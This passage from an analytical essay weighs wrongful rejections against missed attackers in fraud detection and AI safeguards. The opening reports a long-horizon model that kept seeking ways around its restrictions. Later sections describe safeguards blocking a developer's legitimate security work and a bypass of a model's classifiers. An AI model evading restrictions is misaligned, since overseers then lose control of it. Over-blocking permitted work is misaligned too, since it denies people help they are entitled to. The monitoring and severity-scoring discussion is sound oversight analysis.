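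An agent may adapt even if no outsider has hijacked it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access to the model, retrained it and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue. Among these monitors, this one is the closest match to the claim that adaptation makes gatekeepers stricter. OpenAI called the first version of the new safeguards "deliberately conservative", but within weeks it was tuning them to interrupt users less. It has not said how many of the pauses were false alarms.

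## Which measures reduce wrongful rejections without admitting more attackers?

OpenAI wants its new monitor to interrupt honest users less often. Raising the threshold would do that, but it would also let more dangerous actions through. To reduce wrongful rejections without missing more attackers, a gatekeeper has to change something else, such as the evidence it uses or what happens to people after it flags them.

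### Preventing errors at the source

Some wrongful flags are easy to prevent. California's EDD found that many applicants were entering their date of birth with the day first, as people do in much of the world. It had been sending these applications to staff for manual review. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the errors and resulting delays became less common after EDD made the online form clearer.

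The office recommends that the EDD look for such problems systematically by recording why claims went to manual review and what happened next, then relaxing requirements that applicants usually met in the end. The EDD would also stop asking applicants for 18 months of work history that employers have already reported, because a mismatch with its own records can trigger a review. These changes would do little for skilled thieves, whose copied data already matched, but might help careless ones more. The agency would therefore need to check a sample of the claims it newly lets through.

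### A second test before any penalty

The benefit agency in the first worked example flags 9,000 fraudsters and 49,500 honest applicants. Suppose that, before penalising anyone, it gives everyone it flagged a second test that passes 90% of honest people and catches 90% of fraudsters. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, 8,100 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people fail both.

The second test also clears 900 fraudsters, so misses rise from 1,000 to 1,900. The agency can avoid these extra misses by making both tests stricter. If scores on both are normally distributed, as in the earlier model, a first test that flags 95% of fraudsters will flag 10% of honest applicants. The second test must then catch 94.7% of the flagged fraudsters, and will fail about 17% of the flagged honest people. The agency still stops 9,000 fraudsters but rejects about 17,100 honest applicants instead of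 49,500.

| Second test | Fraudsters stopped | Honest people rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Independent errors | 8,100 | 4,950 | 62% |
| Independent errors, both tests stricter | 9,000 | 17,100 | 34% |
| Clears only half of the honest people flagged | 8,100 | 24,750 | 25% |
| Clears none of the honest people flagged | 8,100 | 49,500 | 14% |

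In the last two rows, the tests tend to fail the same people. The second test fails 10% of all honest applicants, or 99,000 people. These could include all 49,500 whom the first test flagged, in which case the second test would help only fraudsters. For example, a claimant whose hyphenated surname doesn't match her driving licence may also fail a comparison with another database of names. Payslips are a better second test of averaged income, because they show when a person earned the money.

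The AI monitors described earlier give some evidence that second checks work. Anthropic's second check cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that its first had flagged, and SkillGate's cleared about 96% of the harmless files, along with some malicious ones. Anthropic's two checks did much worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, perhaps because the same ambiguity caused errors in both.

An attacker who fails the first test needs to fool only the second, so a weak second test gives attackers a way in. Attackers can also flood the second test with false applications, leaving honest people stuck in the queue. Most of the burden falls on the agency. The stricter version in the table requires 108,500 second tests, which would occupy about 66 full-time officers for a year if each test took an hour.

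### Milder consequences while the gatekeeper checks

A gatekeeper can also make each flag less harmful. In December 2020, the EDD stopped payments on 1.1 million claims before asking for proof of identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that the EDD could have warned claimants and given them 30 days to prove who they were. It could have extended the deadline or made provisional payments for claimants whose documents lay unopened in the mail.

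Thirty days' notice also gives a thief 30 more days of benefits. At the average regular benefit of about $330 a week, that comes to about $1,400 per claim. If all 500,000 claims that the EDD never cleared belonged to thieves who were still drawing benefits, the notice would have cost about $700 million. The real cost would have been lower, because some of those claims belonged to honest people and some had already run out.

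In return, 600,000 honest claimants would have received about $850 million on time instead of weeks late. Even on the pessimistic assumption about thieves, notice would have been worthwhile if delaying a dollar of benefits did at least 83 cents of harm. That much harm is unlikely for a household with savings, but plausible for one that can't pay its rent.

The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion about the debit cards that the EDD had frozen that September. By the agency's figures, only about 5% of those accounts were genuine, so notice would have helped about 20 likely thieves for every honest cardholder. An immediate freeze can be reasonable when the evidence is this strong, but notice is the better choice when it is weak. An agency that doesn't know how accurate its flags are could investigate a few hundred flagged accounts at random before freezing the rest.

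In California, employers fund the regular programme and federal taxpayers funded the pandemic one, so they pay for the delay. The agency could limit the loss by continuing weekly payments during the notice period but holding back large backdated sums. California has adopted a milder measure, a 2021 law that requires the EDD to tell claimants how to correct an error before it disqualifies them for it.

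Milder consequences may also tempt a gatekeeper to flag more people. The agency in the worked example treats a miss as about 58 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. If notice halved the harm of each wrongful flag, the agency's best threshold would flag 8% of honest applicants instead of 5%. Total harm to honest people would fall by about a fifth instead of by half.

### A ceiling on wrongful rejections

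A published ceiling would stop the agency from flagging more people in this way. Enforcing it requires finding out how many rejected people were honest. The Legislative Analyst's Office proposes that California's State Auditor review a random sample of claims the EDD found ineligible, with judges from the independent appeals board helping to decide whether each denial was correct. The office can now only guess that improper denials leave between $500 million and $1 billion in benefits unpaid each year.

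Auditors can estimate how often honest applicants are wrongly flagged from a fairly small sample. If they investigated 1,000 of the 58,500 applicants whom the agency in the example flags, they would find that about 846 were honest. Allowing for chance, they could conclude that the agency wrongly flags between 4.9% and 5.1% of honest applicants. This calculation treats nearly all applicants as honest, which is safe when fraud is rare. The estimate is far more precise than any based on an overturn rate. The auditors would have to look for evidence themselves, since counting an unanswered letter as guilt would repeat the agency's mistake.

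An agency can meet a ceiling on wrongful rejections by leaving some of them out of its count. The EDD left procedural disqualifications out of its reports to the legislature, so the office wants the auditor to examine those too. A ceiling on the average rate also wouldn't protect a group that the detector flags unusually often, such as the applicants with irregular hours in the earlier example.

A ceiling also needs consequences. The federal government already suggests performance targets for state unemployment programmes, but it doesn't penalise states that miss them.

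A ceiling helps attackers, as the 1% cap did in the earlier model, because the gatekeeper can't respond to a better disguise by rejecting more people. Until the gatekeeper finds better evidence, a ceiling protects honest users at the expense of whoever bears the fraud losses.

### Random checks instead of profiles

An agency can also stop using a detector to decide whom to check. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), advises the government to end data-driven profiling and check either everyone or a random sample. The commission argues that profiles keep selecting the same groups, that citizens often don't know about them and so can't challenge them, and that agencies often lack evidence that profiles work better than random samples.

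Random selection has a clear advantage against adaptive attackers, because fraudsters cannot lower their chance of being chosen by disguising themselves. The commission adds that profiling could in theory reduce compliance, since people outside the profile may expect fewer checks and take more risks.

But random checks find few fraudsters when fraud is rare. If the agency in the worked example spent its 58,500 checks on random applicants, it would examine about 585 fraudsters instead of 9,000. Checking all 1,000,000 applicants would include every fraudster but take 17 times as many checks. The commission's case is strongest where a detector does little better than chance, as California's name matching may have done, or where a check is quick and harmless. An agency could also make a tenth of its checks at random. Those 5,850 checks would include about 58 fraudsters, enough to roughly estimate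 the base rate without relying on the detector's flags.

If the government keeps using profiles, the commission wants it to show in advance that they are necessary and don't discriminate. It also recommends a central regulator, because each agency may consider its own profile proportionate while the same people face one check after another. If five agencies each independently had a 20% chance of selecting someone, that person would have a 67% chance of being checked at least once.

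In June 2026 Beckerman, a member of parliament, proposed asking the government to carry out the advice (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The interior minister, Heerma, promised a cabinet response in July (*Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). In mid-October that response was still at the planning stage, according to the ministry's progress letter (Ministerie van BZK, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*, 2026).

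### Verified access for professionals

A security researcher and an attacker may send an AI model the same request, but they differ in who they are and why they are asking. Anthropic therefore lets people apply for an exemption from some of its blocks through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic applies the same idea to a whole model by restricting Mythos 5 to vetted organisations.

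In the earlier model, attackers make up a smaller share of verified users, so the best threshold for that group is higher. Suppose 10,000 people want help with security work, 100 of them are attackers, *d* is 2, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Without verification, the best threshold rejects 56% of honest users. If 8,000 people verify and about one in 10,000 verified users is an attacker, the best threshold for the verified group rejects fewer than 2% of its honest users.

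Attackers now make up about 5% of the 2,000 people who remain unverified, and the best threshold for this group rejects 84% of its honest users. Overall, wrongful rejections fall from about 5,600 to 1,700, but honest people who can't or won't verify themselves are worse off than before.

One such person is the blogger techtipsy, a senior engineer, who describes in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) how he asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product he was working on. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, he would have had to send an identity document, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days for an answer that might be no. He used open-weight models instead, including the Chinese model GLM 5.3, which confirmed the problem and helped to fix it.

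The blogger's account shows that the application itself is a burden, of the kind that Milli and colleagues measured. Because he didn't apply, it can't show how often Anthropic turns honest people away. He also objects that criminals don't ask for approval and can use models without safeguards. This argument is strong where other models can do the work, as they did here, but weak for abilities that only the most capable models have.

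Verification also gives attackers a new target. In California, thieves used doctors' stolen credentials to claim disability benefits, and a verified account at an AI company would be similarly valuable. The developer must therefore keep monitoring verified users, which may be one reason for the data-retention rule. Verification also takes honest users' time and reduces their privacy, and the burden may be greatest for independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them.

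### Scoring a bypass before tightening

After the Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier even though it considered the bypass minor. A common scale of severity could help developers and governments respond in proportion. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
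- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Anthropic then published an early draft of the scale and a list of the harms that Fable 5's classifiers were and were not designed to prevent. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, IT Brief New Zealand reported. By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system modelled on the one security experts use for software flaws. The system grades a bypass by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

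The Amazon bypass would have scored low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work. A government that accepted the scale would have had less reason to impose export controls. But the developer benefits from a low score, so the scale will restrain governments only if they trust whoever applies it. The scale can also speed up tightening, since Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms their severity.

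All four criteria measure the danger from attackers, and none measures how many harmless requests a proposed fix would block. A developer that wanted to weigh both errors would also have to estimate that number.

Attackers could exploit the scale by combining several bypasses that each score too low for a quick response. A bypass's score can also change even if the bypass stays the same. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the capability gain falls, which weakens the case for blocking honest users. So far there is no evidence that either version of the scale has reduced wrongful rejections.

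### Human review and appeals

Michigan agreed in 2017 not to use MiDAS without human review. Human review is a second test, so the arithmetic above applies to it. Suppose reviewers confirm half of the 58,500 flagged applications without reading them and examine the rest with the 90% accuracy assumed earlier. The agency then wrongly rejects 27,225 honest people, compared with 4,950 if reviewers read every flagged application.

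Michigan's staff helped make many false findings, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved dangerous commands, which suggests that reviewers often accept what a system shows them. Neither case isolates the machine's influence, since Michigan's staff also worked under faulty rules and the testers had little at stake. An agency could measure the problem directly by adding known innocent cases to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they wrongly confirm.

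Requiring specific evidence for a decision may work better than requiring a reviewer to consider it. For example, since November 2019 the Australian government has not relied on averaged income alone to establish a welfare debt. An outsider can check whether a file contains payslips far more easily than whether an officer thought about the case.

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they don't automatically change the rule that caused them. California's judges overturned most of the procedural disqualifications that workers appealed during the pandemic, yet state law didn't require the EDD to revisit its procedures. The Legislative Analyst's Office explains that only decisions by the full appeals board set precedents that bind the agency. Because the EDD doesn't appeal when a single judge rules against it, those cases never reach the full board. For a similar reason, Robodebt continued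 despite its tribunal defeats.

The office wants the board to have the power to set policy. It also suggests a surcharge for employers who dispute a former worker's claim without good grounds. A dispute now costs an employer almost nothing and can delay the worker's money for months. One version would charge the employer's account 125% of the cost of the claim instead of 100%. This would discourage false accusations without making it easier for a thief to claim, though it might also deter some employers from reporting real problems.

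### Access to evidence

A person can't easily appeal against a score without seeing what produced it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of 11 where they obtained none. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so better access would not necessarily raise the success rate by as much. The sample of resolved cases without access is also small, and another 17 such cases were still unresolved.

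Stewart proposes letting people test a system with altered information about themselves to see whether the decision changes. Someone refused a benefit might learn that the reason was a wrong address. But a fraudster could use the same tests to find the threshold, and a gang with thousands of stolen identities could run thousands of tests. For high-risk areas, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests, which would make the tests harder to abuse but more expensive for honest people.

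The Dutch government kept almost everything secret about SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to pick out people for fraud investigations. It refused to give even parliament the details, arguing that fraudsters could use them to escape detection. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to privacy. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, stress that the ruling's immediate effects were limited because it depended on the circumstances of the case. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that it makes sense for the state to use new technology for it.

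Secrecy matters more for some indicators than others. The government had itself given examples of possible signs of hidden wealth, including a sharp rise in a bank balance and ownership of several garages. A fraudster who learns that bank balances are checked can move the money, but selling garages is more trouble. An agency can therefore safely reveal indicators that are hard to fake, and it can show honest people the data it holds about them without publishing its threshold.

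### European rules on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows them, it generally requires safeguards, such as the right to have a human step in and to contest the result. An agency might try to avoid these duties by having an official sign off on every score. In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on that score.

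The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits or to reclaim them. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits and override it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

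Such duties do little if agencies can classify their own systems as not high-risk. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme cites a 2025 study which found that Dutch government bodies had classified only 13 of 370 algorithms as high-risk. The researchers disputed the bodies' assessment, and in early 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned that public bodies were misclassifying algorithms to avoid the transparency rules.
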